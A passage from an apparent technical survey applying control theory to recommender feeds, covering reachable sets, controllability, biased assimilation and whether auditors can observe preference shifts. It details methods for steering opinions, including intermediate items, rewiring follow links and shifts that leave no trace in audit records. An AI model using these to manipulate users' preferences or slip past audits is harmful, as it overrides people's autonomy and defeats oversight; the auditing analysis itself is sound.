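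Under either recommender, opinions always settle within the range of the users' first opinions. These engagement-seeking feeds can spread an extreme view that someone already holds, but they cannot push people beyond it. The bounds l and m allow for opinions outside this range because they also cover feeds with other aims.

### Many topics

The many-topic model of Mariano and Frasca also has anchors. A person's opinion on a topic depends on their contacts' views, their inner belief on the topic, the platform's recommendation, and their own views on related topics. The platform chooses recommendations to maximize engagement minus penalties for extreme opinions, departures from the course opinions would take without recommendations, strong recommendations, and recommendations far from the person's present view.

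Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask when minimizing this cost gives a sensible policy. If the weights are the same for all people and topics, their condition is

d + p + c > (e + 2c)² / (4(k + c)),

where e is the weight on engagement and the others are the weights on departures (d), extreme opinions (p), mismatch (c) and strong recommendations (k). If it holds, the standard theory supplies a policy under which opinions settle.

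If it fails, a best policy may exist but still make opinions grow without limit. In other cases, the platform can get ever closer to the lowest possible cost, but no policy attains it, or the usual method of constructing a steady policy doesn't work. In one example with ten people and two topics, views on the second topic settle, while the average view on the first grows exponentially. On the first topic, the optimal feed always recommends a position 2.5 times as strong as the person's current one, however extreme that becomes. Without recommendations, the same people's opinions would settle.

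The model puts no hard limit on inputs, so these results identify dangerous objectives but do not give a reachable set. With a limit, one can calculate bounds like those of Sprenger and colleagues. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, simulate 20 people with three topics and weights that meet the condition (e is 0.6, and the condition would hold up to about 2.9). If recommendations had to stay on a scale from −1 to 1, a feed with other aims could still move each of these people's opinions across 74% to 80% of that scale, because a well-behaved objective does not change which opinions are reachable.

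The paper also compares a recommender that uses everyone's opinions with two that use only those of a person's own group and neighboring groups. All three lead people to the same final opinions, though their opinions change differently along the way, because the designers first calculate the final opinions from a complete model of the network. Restricting the data that a feed uses from day to day therefore does not by itself limit how far it can shift people's opinions.

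## When an AI could in principle reach any preference

No feed can push the two anchored people outside the box from l to m, yet the pair passes the rank test for controllability, which is named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman. For two people who share one feed, passing means that the determinant of [B AB] is not zero. Here B = (0.25, 0.4) and AB = (0.1, 0.1), so

det [ B  AB ] = 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.015.

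Formally, then, the feed can bring these people to any pair of opinions, such as (0.9, 0.1). From their first opinions of 0.3 and 0.5, two items lead to

x(2) = (0.205, 0.21) + u(0)(0.1, 0.1) + u(1)(0.25, 0.4).

The first item acts through AB, because each person has passed its effect on to the other by the time the second item arrives. The second acts on each person directly, through B. Reaching (0.9, 0.1) requires u(0) ≈ 20.4 and u(1) ≈ −5.4, but items run only from 0 to 1. The first input would also send the opinions to about (5.4, 8.4) before the second is applied.

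If the feed can use only items that exist, the pairs of opinions it can produce in two steps form a thin parallelogram with corners at (0.205, 0.21), (0.305, 0.31), (0.455, 0.61) and (0.555, 0.71). Its area is 0.015, the absolute value of the determinant. The rank test shows only whether this area is nonzero, but an influence bound depends on the set's size and location. More time adds little, because an item's effect shrinks to a tenth every two steps. In the long run the area grows to about 0.0185, which is 9% of the box between the two people's lowest and highest opinions.

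### The Gramian as a measure of effort

Between "possible" and "impossible" lies the question of effort. Control theorists often measure it by energy, the sum of the squared inputs, and calculate it from the controllability Gramian:

The controllability Gramian over T steps, W_T, is the sum of AᵏBBᵀ(Aᵀ)ᵏ from k = 0 to k = T − 1, where the superscript ᵀ marks a transpose.

Each term is one column of the rank test, AᵏB, multiplied by its own transpose, for k from 0 to T − 1. The least energy needed to shift the opinions at step T by z from where they would be with zero input is zᵀW⁻¹z.

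For the two people and two steps, W is [[0.0725, 0.11], [0.11, 0.17]]. The movement that takes the least energy raises both opinions together, and the movement that takes the most raises the first while lowering the second. For the same distance, the latter takes about 260 times as much energy, or inputs about 16 times as large. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) describes the same unevenness in larger networks.

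A network can pass the rank test and still take an enormous amount of energy to control. In *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) give the example of a chain in which the controller acts only on the first member and each member passes on half of what it receives. The chain passes the rank test at any length, but with n members, moving it one unit in the hardest direction takes 4ⁿ⁻¹ units of energy. If inputs are no larger than 1, the tenth member moves by at most 0.002. They also prove that if a network is symmetric, disturbances in it die out, and the number of directly controlled members stays fixed, the worst-case energy grows exponentially with the network's size.

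Pasqualetti and colleagues judge a network by the direction that takes the most energy to move it in, because they want a controller that can reach every state. Someone setting an influence bound has more reason to worry about the directions that take little energy. A network can fail the rank test and still be easy to push in one direction, as with the reader whose views on two issues always moved together.

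Energy is also only a stand-in for the limit on each input. Ten items of size 1 or less have a total energy of at most 10, so any state that needs more is out of reach in ten steps. A state that needs less may also be out of reach, because the lowest-energy inputs that lead to it may be negative, which isn't allowed. The limit is easy to state for a fixed stock of articles, but much harder to state for an AI that writes its own messages.

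### Why one message cannot separate similar people

Suppose two people each give weight 0.3 to the other, 0.4 to a shared feed and 0.3 to their own first opinion. Subtracting one update rule from the other gives the gap d between them:

d(t+1) = −0.3d(t) + 0.3d(0).

The feed's input has canceled out, so the feed can move the two as a pair but can't affect the gap between them. If they start 0.2 apart, they settle about 0.046 apart, and if they start together, they stay together.

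A network has a symmetry if people can be rearranged without changing the influence weights or anyone's exposure to the input. *Controllability and Stabilizability Analysis of Signed Consensus Networks* (2017) restates the known result that such a symmetry rules out controllability in a network with one input where people only average their opinions. If some people move away from others' views, symmetry alone no longer guarantees this, but it does if the network also divides into two camps, with friendly ties inside each and hostile ties between them. According to *Controlling consensus in networks with symmetries* (2020), the controller cannot control differences within a symmetric group but can still steer the group's common opinion if its members start in agreement or their differences die out.

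Exact symmetry is rare, but near-symmetry is almost as restrictive. If the second person gives the feed a weight of 0.41 instead of 0.4, and their first opinion a weight of 0.29, the pair passes the rank test. But the feed can still change the gap between their opinions by at most 0.014.

A shared feed can more easily separate people who differ more, but the gap it can create is limited. Suppose two unanchored readers start with the same opinion, and one gives each article a weight of 0.1 while the other gives it 0.2. A shared feed can put them at most 0.27 apart, and only briefly, for instance by showing opposing articles for a long time and then six supportive ones in a row. Separate feeds could bring them close to opposite ends of the scale.

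The same rank test applies to any finite group. *Ensemble Feedback Stabilization of Linear Systems* (2023) stacks the members into one large system, and a shared input can control the group exactly when that system passes the test. *Controllability of ensembles of linear dynamical systems* (2015) concludes that a single broadcast input cannot uniformly control a continuous population whose linear dynamics depend analytically on more than three parameters. Steering only the average is a weaker aim. *Structural Averaged Controllability for Linear Ensemble Systems* (2026) calls a population averaged controllable if a common input can bring its average to any value in any given time, regardless of where individual members end up. This definition, too, puts no limit on the input's size.

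Personalizing the feed, so that the two anchored people can receive different items, lets it reach the whole box instead of 9% of it. Alternating the items can briefly put their opinions 0.539 apart, while constant items can keep them at most 0.317 apart. The larger gap is possible because neither person gives any direct weight to their own current opinion, so real opinions would probably swing less.

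### Steering through a few people

A campaign may reach only a few people at a time. Joseph, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Controllability of Network Opinion in Erdős-Rényi Graphs Using Sparse Control Inputs*, model a manipulator who can add an input of any size to the opinions of at most s people per step, and can choose a different permitted group each time. Everyone else's influence works by averaging, and nobody has an anchor. The manipulator can reach every state in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

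- The system would be controllable if the manipulator could act on all the permitted groups at once.
- For at least one permitted group S, the matrix [A I_S] has rank N, where N is the number of people and I_S contains the columns of the identity matrix that belong to S.

The second condition matters because averaging can erase differences. Two people who give the same sources the same weights get identical opinions from the network at every step, so only a direct input to one of them can make their opinions differ.

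Joseph and colleagues apply this to Erdős–Rényi networks, in which every pair of people has the same chance p of a link. For two-way links, their theorem assumes that p lies between 1/(N − s) and 1 − 1/(N − s), that everyone belongs to some permitted group, and that the weights come from a continuous distribution of a particular form. The probability of controllability then approaches 1 as the network grows, provided s grows more slowly than some power of N with an exponent below 1. For one-way links, the lower limit on p is higher by a factor proportional to log(N − s).

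Under the theorem, a network with two-way links is controllable with probability at least 1 − C exp(−c(pN)^(1/32)), where the constants C and c are unspecified. Even if pN, the average number of contacts per person, were a million, (pN)^(1/32) would be only about 1.5, so the theorem gives no usable figure for a real network. In simulations with p = 0.2, networks of more than about 30 people were nearly always controllable. In simulated power-law networks, where a few people have very many contacts, the probability of controllability fell as the network grew.

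Hansen and Ghrist (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, model people who can express opinions different from the ones they hold, and can tell different neighbors different things. A controller acts continuously on a fixed group of these people. In the long run, the controller can steer the network towards any pattern of private opinions in which everyone appears to agree with their neighbors, if the only such pattern with zero for everyone in the group is the one with zero for everyone in the network.

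In a connected network where people express their opinions honestly, an AI could in principle bring everyone to a given opinion by controlling one person. Holding that person at 0.9, which is a possible input, eventually brings everyone to 0.9. This works only if nobody is anchored to their first opinion. Without the feed, the second person in the anchored pair would give two-thirds of their weight to the first person and one-third to their own first opinion of 0.5. Complete control of the first person could then move the second only between 0.167 and 0.833.

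### Steering while learning who is susceptible

*On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues, 2026) shows that an influencer can steer people's opinions even without knowing how strongly each person responds. In each round, the influencer moves person i a fraction hᵢuᵢ of the way towards a common target, where hᵢ is the person's susceptibility and uᵢ is the effort spent on them. The resulting opinions then mix across the network.

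The paper's convergence theorem requires opinions and the target to lie between 0 and 1, and every hᵢuᵢ to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, everyone converges on the target if effort is steady. If effort varies over time, it must also not fade too quickly. Under the paper's schedule of shrinking effort, opinions can stop short of the target.

This model takes its mixing rule from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but the opinions at the end of each round become the anchors for the next, so anchors offer no lasting protection.

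If the susceptibilities are known, a budget of

(1/h₁ + … + 1/hₙ) × ln(initial distance / permitted distance)

is enough to bring everyone within the permitted distance, given enough rounds. For two people with susceptibilities of 0.5 and 0.25, cutting the largest distance to a tenth takes at most about 13.8 units of effort, two-thirds of it spent on the less susceptible person. An auditor needs the opposite kind of result, a budget that is certainly too small, and this formula doesn't supply one.

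When the susceptibilities are unknown, the algorithm alternates between estimating them and steering. It estimates them by comparing predicted opinions with observed ones, which requires knowing the network and seeing everyone's opinion. Everyone must also stay some distance from the target during the estimation, because pushing a person who is already there gives no information about their susceptibility. In simulations, opinions ended up further from the target for the same budget when the algorithm had to learn the susceptibilities than when it knew them. But Paul and colleagues point out that steering works without accurate estimates, as long as every hᵢuᵢ stays in the permitted range. Knowing an upper limit on each person's susceptibility is enough to ensure that.

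### Rival influencers

Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, study several influencers with different goals for the same people. At each step, each influencer chooses one input, of any size, to minimize the squared distance between people's next opinions and the opinions it wants, plus a penalty weight γ times its squared input. If every influencer's γ is positive, each step has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a combination of inputs that no influencer would change alone, however much their goals conflict.

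Where opinions can settle depends on how many independent ways the rivals have to influence people. If the equations for the resting point have a unique solution, the possible resting points form a set whose dimension is the rank of B. Even in a network of a million people, one broadcaster can move the resting point only along a line, and two rivals who affect people in different proportions can move it only within a plane. Opinions can move outside this set before they settle.

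Competition can also prevent opinions from settling. In an example with three rivals who affect everyone equally and respond simultaneously to one another's last inputs, opinions settle only if γ exceeds 7.5. At γ = 6, opinions grow without limit, but they settle if the rivals take turns. In another example, competition raised two rivals' combined cost by 16.8% compared with a joint plan from the same state. This cost measures the influencers' losses, not whether the people they influence are better off.

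Competition between feeds also doesn't justify a smaller influence bound. If two feeds share the weight that one feed used to have, they can still push preferences to the same extremes whenever their objectives match, for example when both are optimized for the same clicks.

### Changing who listens to whom

A platform can also steer opinions by recommending new accounts to follow, which changes A instead of the input. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rewiring the Majority* whether adding at most k links can raise the median settled opinion to a given threshold. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard even when any missing link may be added, all initial opinions are 0 or 1, everyone is equally susceptible and the threshold is fixed.

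Approximate methods still found ways to reverse majorities in three real networks by adding links. The number of links had to increase by about 11% in a network of 1,224 political blogs, 27% in a Twitter network of 548 users, and 5% in a Reddit network that started close to the threshold. The simulations set everyone's susceptibility to 0.8 and assumed that users accept every recommended link and give equal weight to everyone they follow.

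As with the search for the best stooges, this difficulty hinders an auditor who must find the worst case more than it protects people, because a manipulator needs only one set of links that works.

A looser bound can be computed without the search. A person with susceptibility λ and first opinion s settles between (1 − λ)s and (1 − λ)s + λ, whatever the network's links. At λ = 0.8, someone who starts at 0 could settle as high as 0.8, so the bound does not rule out a reversed majority. If λ were below 0.5, nobody who started at 0 could reach 0.5, however the platform rewired the network.

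## Reachable sets when people drift towards what they already like

In the models so far, every item moves people towards its own position, whether or not they agree with it. Under biased assimilation, people instead accept what fits their views and become more opposed to what doesn't. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019) turned this into an update rule for a population that sees the same messages. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) applied the rule to feeds that choose items for each person separately.

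The preference state p and each item q are lists of numbers, one per attribute, such as a film's genre or theme. The model scales both to length 1, so only their directions matter. A person's liking for an item, or affinity, is the inner product p·q, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. After the person consumes item q,

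p(t+1) = w/‖w‖, with w = p(t) + η(p(t)·q)q.

Here η > 0 is the person's susceptibility, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A person moves towards q if they like it and towards its opposite, −q, if they dislike it. An item at exactly 90° has no effect.

Hązła and colleagues justify the fixed length as a "budget of importance", so someone who starts to care more about one topic must care less about others. The model therefore cannot represent a person who loses interest in everything.

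### One item shown repeatedly

Split p into a part along q and a part at right angles to it. The update multiplies the first part by 1 + η and leaves the second alone, and the rescaling affects both equally. The ratio of the second part to the first is the tangent of the angle φ between person and item, so

tan φ(t+1) = tan φ(t)/(1 + η).

Squaring both sides gives the recursion in Dean and Morgenstern's proof, where c = cos φ is the affinity:

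c(t+1)⁻² − 1 = (1 + η)⁻² (c(t)⁻² − 1).

Suppose the person starts with an affinity of 0.5, which is an angle of 60°, and η is 0.1. After 20 showings of the item, the tangent falls from 1.73 to 0.26, the angle is about 14° and the affinity is about 0.97. (The formula in the paper's proposition has the exponent −t where the proof gives −2t. With −t, the affinity would be only 0.83.) Someone who starts at −0.5 ends at −0.97.

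Dean and Morgenstern also consider people whose susceptibility falls in proportion to 1/t as they see more items. This slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

### Why high ratings are easy to get

If the feed's goal is high ratings, and a rating equals the affinity, the feed can get close to the maximum total by showing almost any item the person likes at all. In the example, an item that starts at 0.5 gets a total of about 995.5 out of a possible 1,000 over 1,000 showings. An item that starts at 0.9 would get about 999.4. Finding the better match raises the total by less than half a percent, because the person comes to like either one.

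The feed can find a liked item by trial. Given two items that point in sufficiently different directions, one liked and one disliked, it shows one for a while and switches to the other if the ratings add up to less than zero. Even with noisy ratings, the expected total shortfall from perfect ratings grows only logarithmically with the number of items shown. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that, under these dynamics, policies do well by learning very little about people and changing their preferences to suit the content.

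Mode collapse is a local loss of variety in preferences. If a feed always shows each person the closest item in its catalogue, everyone near that item ends up with the same preferences. For example, if two items are 60° apart and people are spread evenly between them, a continuous range of tastes shrinks to two. Polarization splits a whole population between opposite poles, whereas mode collapse can happen around every item in a large catalogue.

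### How far a feed can turn someone

The bounds for anchored people hold because a more supportive item never lowers anyone's opinion. When people drift towards what they already like, a more supportive item can lower someone's opinion, so the trajectories under constant support and constant opposition no longer enclose all the others.

A limit on each step still exists. The largest angle δ by which one item can turn a person satisfies

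tan δ = η/(2√(1 + η)),

which gives about 2.7° when η is 0.1. The item that achieves this is about 46° away, since closer items agree too much with the person to change them and more distant ones barely register. If the catalogue has an item in every direction, the N-step reachable set is every direction within about 2.7N degrees of the start. Sixty-six items are then enough to reverse someone's preferences completely. A single repeated item can never turn anyone by as much as 90°.

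With a sparse catalogue, the reachable set depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose preferences have two attributes, so that each state is a point on a circle, and the catalogue has one item at 0° and one at 120°. A person at 20° likes the first item and slightly dislikes the second, so showing them the second item pushes them towards −60°. The feed can move them only between −60° and 20°. A person at 40° likes both items, the second only slightly, and the feed can move them anywhere between −60° and 180°, a range three times as wide. But if the feed first moves this person below 30°, where they begin to dislike the second item, no sequence of these two items can bring them back above 30°.

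A third item at 60° removes the barrier. The person at 20° likes it and moves towards it until they are close enough to like the item at 120°. Once they are past 90° they dislike the item at 0°, and the feed can show them that item to push them on towards 180°. With these three items, the feed can take anyone round the whole circle. Hązła and colleagues suggest that much real persuasion works through such intermediate steps, by presenting something new as similar to something the person already approves of.

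In their advertising example, nobody has an opinion on a new product, so an advertisement about the product alone has no effect. The advertiser instead combines the product (weight 0.75) with an existing value (weight 0.66). With η = 1, seeing the advertisement once moves a person who cares only about that value from 0 to 0.33 on the product if they support the value, and to −0.33 if they oppose it.

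### A shared feed can separate similar people

In the linear models, a shared feed could do little to separate people with similar opinions and similar influence weights, but under biased assimilation it can drive them to opposite poles. Suppose two people are at 89° and 91° from an item, so the first barely likes it and the second barely dislikes it. With η = 0.1, showing both of them the item sixty times moves them to about 11° and 169°, which widens the gap between their preferences from 2° to almost 159°.

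Random messages have a similar effect. Hązła and colleagues prove that if everyone sees the same messages, drawn uniformly from all directions, the angle between any two people converges to either 0° or 180° with probability 1. They also prove that the expected angle never changes, so the chance that two people end up as opposites is their initial angle divided by 180°, or one in three for people who start 60° apart.

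An influencer who wants as many people as possible to adopt a given position does best to find the half of the sphere that contains the most people, gather them around any convenient point, and only then move them towards the target position. Everyone else converges on the opposite position. Finding that half, or even approximating it within any constant factor, is computationally hard, as is finding the best stooges.

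### Holding preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern propose a different goal for the feed, which is to keep p(t) close to the person's starting preferences p(0). Always showing the closest item fails unless it matches exactly, because the person drifts to it. Their method draws items at random with fixed probabilities α₁, …, α_N. Before rescaling, the expected next state is (I + ηΣ)p, where

Σ = α₁q₁q₁ᵀ + … + α_N q_N q_Nᵀ.

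An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that Σ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Repeated updates turn the person's preferences towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, called the dominant eigenvector. The feed can hold someone at p(0) only if its probabilities make p(0) the dominant eigenvector.

Whether it can hold a direction v in this way depends on two conditions:

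- After reversing any items that have negative affinity with v, one can write v as a sum of items with non-negative weights. In geometric terms, v lies in their conical hull. Some choice of probabilities then makes v an eigenvector.
- For some such choice, the eigenvalue of v is the largest.

Suppose the person is at 0° and the catalogue has items at 30° and −30°. Showing each item half the time gives eigenvalues of 0.75 for the person's direction and 0.25 for the direction at right angles to it, so the mixture holds them at 0°. If the items are at 60° and −60° instead, 0° still lies between them and meets the first condition, but the two eigenvalues are swapped, so the mixture doesn't hold the person there. The person starts out liking both items equally. The first one shown moves them towards it, and later items increase the shift until they like one and dislike the other.

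A computer can check both conditions efficiently and find the best probabilities by solving a convex programme, a type of optimization problem in which any local optimum is also a global one. In terms of the probabilities α and the eigenvalue λ of v, the problem is to

maximize 2λ − (λ₁(Σ) + λ₂(Σ)), subject to Σv = λv, λI − Σ ⪰ 0, α ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_N = 1.

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of Σ. The first constraint makes v an eigenvector of Σ. The second requires that λI − Σ have no negative eigenvalues, which makes v the dominant eigenvector. The objective then equals λ₁ − λ₂, and the wider this gap is, the faster preferences return to v after a disturbance.

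The calculation also works when v is not the person's starting point. With items at 30° and −30°, changing the shares from 50–50 to about 61–39 moves the person from 0° to 10°, and other shares lead to any direction between the two items. More generally, if no item matches p(0) or its opposite, a mixture that holds the person still must contain items that would each move them if shown alone. So any catalogue that can hold preferences still can also move them, unless it contains only the person's exact match, its opposite and items at right angles to it, which have no effect.

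Even when a platform uses the method, how much people's preferences still vary depends on how their susceptibility changes. If susceptibility η stays at 0.1, a random mixture of the two items holds the person around 0°, but their preference keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 7°. Strictly alternating the items would keep it within about 2.3° of 0°.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that preferences converge on the target with high probability if susceptibility falls over time, but the constants in the theorem are very large. In the two-item example, with 95% confidence and one unspecified constant set to its stated maximum of 175, the bound is uninformative until the system has made nearly nine billion recommendations. The method also needs the person's starting preferences, which a real feed would have to infer from ratings.

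### Two models in which disliked items do not repel

In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) assume that people drift towards every item they see, in steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t. The long-run reachable set is then the convex hull of the items, the set of all their weighted averages. The shrinking steps do not make this set smaller, because their sum grows without limit.

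The recommender in this model estimates the person's preferences as if they were fixed. It shows each item with a probability proportional to e raised to a times the estimated rating. A small a means that the feed explores widely, and a large a means that it concentrates on whatever seems to rate best. Take a single attribute and two items, at 1 and −1. Preferences can settle only at a value y that satisfies

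y = tanh(ay).

If a is at most 1, the only solution is 0, so everyone ends up indifferent between the items. If a is 2, people settle near 0.96 or −0.96, usually on the side they started on. The reachable set is the interval from −1 to 1 in both cases, and a only affects where people end up within it under this policy.

When a is 2, zero still satisfies the equation, but even the smallest preference in either direction grows, so this resting point is unstable. This contradicts a theorem by Lankireddy and colleagues that every such resting point is stable. The proof leaves out how the recommendations respond to changes in the estimate.

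At any resting point of this one-person model, the feed's estimate of the person's preferences is correct, even though it was based on the false assumption that they were fixed. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that a feed has left people's preferences unchanged.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, use a similar averaging rule to study the effect of random variety in a feed. Their feed shows the most supportive content to people above the midpoint of an opinion scale and the most opposing content to people below it. With probability ε, it instead shows an item from a random point on the scale. When ε is 0.2, people on the supportive side hover around 0.9 instead of approaching the supportive extreme of 1. As with Rossi and colleagues' feed, more variety reduces engagement, at least if people engage only with what they agree with.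 De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that offends or enrages them.

Showing people random variety thus has opposite effects in the two kinds of model. It draws people towards the middle if they average what they see, but splits them into two opposed camps if they react by biased assimilation and all see the same random items. A regulator who required diverse feeds would need to know which model describes people better.

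### Steering people who choose from a menu

*Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) treats recommendation as one case of a general problem in nonlinear control. The paper calls a system locally controllable if, from any state, some permitted input takes it to any chosen state within a small surrounding ball. In the weaker version of the definition, the ball's radius is a fixed fraction of the distance to the edge of the state space. The ball includes the current state, so a locally controllable system can always be held still as well as moved in any direction.

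In Brown and colleagues' recommendation model, a platform shows menus of k items from a catalogue of n. The person chooses according to scores that depend on their past choices, and the state is a running average of those choices. The model restricts the state to patterns of choice that the platform can produce regardless of the person's history. Within that set, the system is locally controllable if the lowest possible score is more than (k − 1)/(n − 1) of the highest. For menus of five items from a catalogue of 100, the lowest score only has to be more than about 4% of the highest.

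The platform can then take the person from any pattern inside the set to any other. This takes at most ⌈d / (θr)⌉ rounds, where d is the distance between the two patterns, r is the smaller of their distances to the edge of the set, and θ is the minimum weight of the newest choice in the running average. Unlike the rank test, this result uses only menus that the platform could show. But the state describes habits of choice, and someone may keep choosing a thing without wanting it more. The result also assumes that the platform knows exactly how the person responds.

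### Evidence on biased assimilation and boredom

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024) describes biased assimilation as "well documented". Hązła and colleagues are more cautious. They cite an experiment in which social media users who followed accounts with opposing views kept their political opinions and often became more extreme, but they also acknowledge limited evidence that exposure to conflicting views can reduce polarization in some settings, an effect their model does not allow for.

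Some experiments discussed earlier fit the model poorly. In the budgeting task of Friedkin and colleagues, members who started with a wrong answer adopted the correct one instead of moving away from it. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, support rose mainly among people who had not backed the petition before. Both results count against biased assimilation as a general rule, though they don't rule it out on questions tied to identity or politics.

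The model also assumes that people consume everything the feed shows them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users decide whether to consume a recommendation based on their current opinions. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012), readers accept or refuse recommended books. If people skip what they dislike, the feed cannot use disliked items to push them. The person at 20° in the two-item example could then move only between 0° and 20°, a quarter of the previous range.

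*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) lists several other rules that researchers have proposed: "mere exposure" models, models in which people may be attracted, repelled or unaffected, and models in which a click raises the preference for an item while an ignored recommendation lowers it. An auditor could compute a different reachable set from each.

Boredom has the opposite effect to biased assimilation, since people like an item less the more they see of it. Dean and Morgenstern cite work by Wang and Lin suggesting that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations. Consistent with this, users in Kirk and colleagues' chatbot trial found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over the weeks. By contrast, Lankireddy and colleagues cite a study of film recommendations by Nguyen and colleagues, in which people who followed a narrowing set of suggestions had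 a positive experience.

Making η negative is a crude way to represent boredom. With η = −0.1, twenty showings reduce an affinity of 0.5 to about 0.07. The feed can no longer make someone like an item by repeating it, but it can still steer them by showing other items. If preferences have two attributes, repeatedly showing the item at right angles to a target makes the person tire of that item and turn towards the target. Boredom therefore doesn't necessarily reduce how far a feed could move someone.

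## Whether a person's preferences can be observed well enough

A person's preferences can't be observed directly. Kanwal and Tran treat preferences and beliefs as hidden variables that an AI has to infer from behavior, feedback and language, and an auditor who wants to bound the AI's influence has to infer them too. How much an error in that inference matters depends on how the person responds to influence. An error about the news reader's starting opinion matters less after every article if the reader has no anchor, but it continues to matter if the reader is anchored.

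The anchored reader's opinion settles at 0.75x(0) + 0.25u. With x(0) = 0.3, the long-run interval runs from 0.225 to 0.475. If the auditor knows only that x(0) lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the interval widens to 0.15 to 0.55, and waiting longer does not narrow it.

Uncertainty about x(0) has less effect on a limit on the shift from the baseline. Without the feed, this reader would stay at x(0), so the feed can move them up by at most 0.25(1 − x(0)) and down by at most 0.25x(0). If x(0) = 0.3, those limits are 0.175 and 0.075. If x(0) is known only to be between 0.2 and 0.4, they rise only to 0.2 and 0.1.

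Under biased assimilation, a small error in measuring a person's preferences can greatly change which preferences a feed appears able to lead them to. With items at 0° and 120°, a feed can turn a person who starts just above 30° all the way to 180°, but it can only turn someone who starts just below 30° in the other direction.

### The test for linear models

Suppose the state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and the record contains y(t) = Cx(t), where C picks out what the auditor sees. If the auditor knows the inputs and the matrices, the record determines the starting state exactly when the matrix with the rows

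C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹

has rank n, the number of entries in the state. The first row covers what shows at once, and the later rows cover what shows only after it has affected something visible.

An auditor who arrives late has to find the anchored reader's anchor s as well as their current opinion, so the state is (x, s). If surveys reveal x, the rows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.3), and the reader passes the test. Two surveys and the article shown between them give

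s = (x(t+1) − 0.6x(t) − 0.1u(t)) / 0.3.

Dividing by 0.3 magnifies errors. If each survey is off by up to 0.02, the estimate of the anchor can be off by about 0.11. Like the rank test for controllability, this test shows only whether the task is possible.

For the two anchored people who share a feed, a late auditor has to work out four values: each person's current opinion and anchor. If the auditor surveys only the first person, the observability rank is 3 instead of 4, so the survey can't determine all four. Raising the first person's anchor by 0.01 while lowering the second person's anchor by 0.1 and their current opinion by 0.02 would never change the first person's record. The auditor could therefore misplace the second person's long-run range by up to 0.1 in either direction.

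*Cluster Prediction for Opinion Dynamics from Partial Observations* (2020) proves a related result for a linear model of a group. If more than one member goes unobserved, the auditor cannot work out everyone's trajectory from the record of the others. Two unobserved members whose opinions lie on opposite sides of the observed ones can cancel out each other's influence, so moving both further out changes nothing the auditor sees.

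### Influence that leaves no trace in behavior

The Kalman decomposition combines the tests for observability and controllability. It divides the state of a linear system into four parts, according to whether the input can move a part and whether that part affects the output. For an influence bound, the worrying part is the one that the AI can move but the record doesn't show.

The reader has views on two issues, and the feed chooses articles on each separately. If the record contains only reactions to the first issue, ten supportive articles on the second move the reader's view on it from 0.3 to 0.756 without changing the recorded behavior. An auditor could still see what the feed did from the list of articles shown, and could calculate the resulting view if they also knew the weight of each article.

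But the record offers no way to estimate that weight, because the data would look the same whether articles on the second issue had no effect or each moved the reader halfway to its own position. If each article did move the reader halfway, ten articles would take the reader to 0.999. More data of the same kind will not narrow this range, but even a few survey questions about the second issue would.

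An AI can cause such a shift without aiming at it. If every article takes the same position on both issues, a feed optimized for clicks on the first issue will also shift the reader's view on the second. A penalty on estimated preference shift would also miss this shift if the estimate came from the same clicks.

### Recovering a starting preference from ratings

Dean and Morgenstern study when ratings reveal a person's starting preference under biased assimilation, where each rated item also changes that preference. They prove that the starting preference is locally recoverable if the items shown span the space, meaning they point in as many independent directions as there are attributes. Locally recoverable means that no other nearby starting preference would produce the same ratings.

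If the auditor also knows the susceptibility η, the ratings determine the starting preference outright. The first rating y(0) shows how far the first item moved the person, so the auditor can correct the second rating for that movement:

q(1)·p(0) = y(1)√(1 + (2η + η²)y(0)²) − ηy(0) q(1)·q(0).

The left side is the rating the person would have given the second item at the start. The same correction works for later items, and one item per independent direction gives enough linear equations to solve for p(0).

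This calculation needs exact ratings. Dean and Morgenstern analyze noisy ratings only for the easier task of finding an item the person likes. They leave estimating the preference itself from noisy ratings to future work.

Ordinary ratings are far from exact. If affinities from −1 to 1 map evenly onto one to five stars, five stars means an affinity of at least 0.6, so the person could be anywhere within 53° of the item. The two people whose reachable ranges differed by a factor of three started at 20° and 40°. If a feed shows them the item at 120° and then the one at 0°, both give three stars and then five.

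Showing the item at 120° three times in a row would tell the two people apart, because on the third showing one would give it two stars and the other four (with η = 0.1). By then, each has moved about 2° away from the other. This change in their preferences is small, but telling them apart would require a larger one if they started closer to the boundary at 30°.

The result also assumes that ratings accurately measure the preference. Dean and Morgenstern call this a "revealed preference" assumption, and suggest that later models should separate what people do from what they truly prefer.

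### Different preferences behind the same behavior

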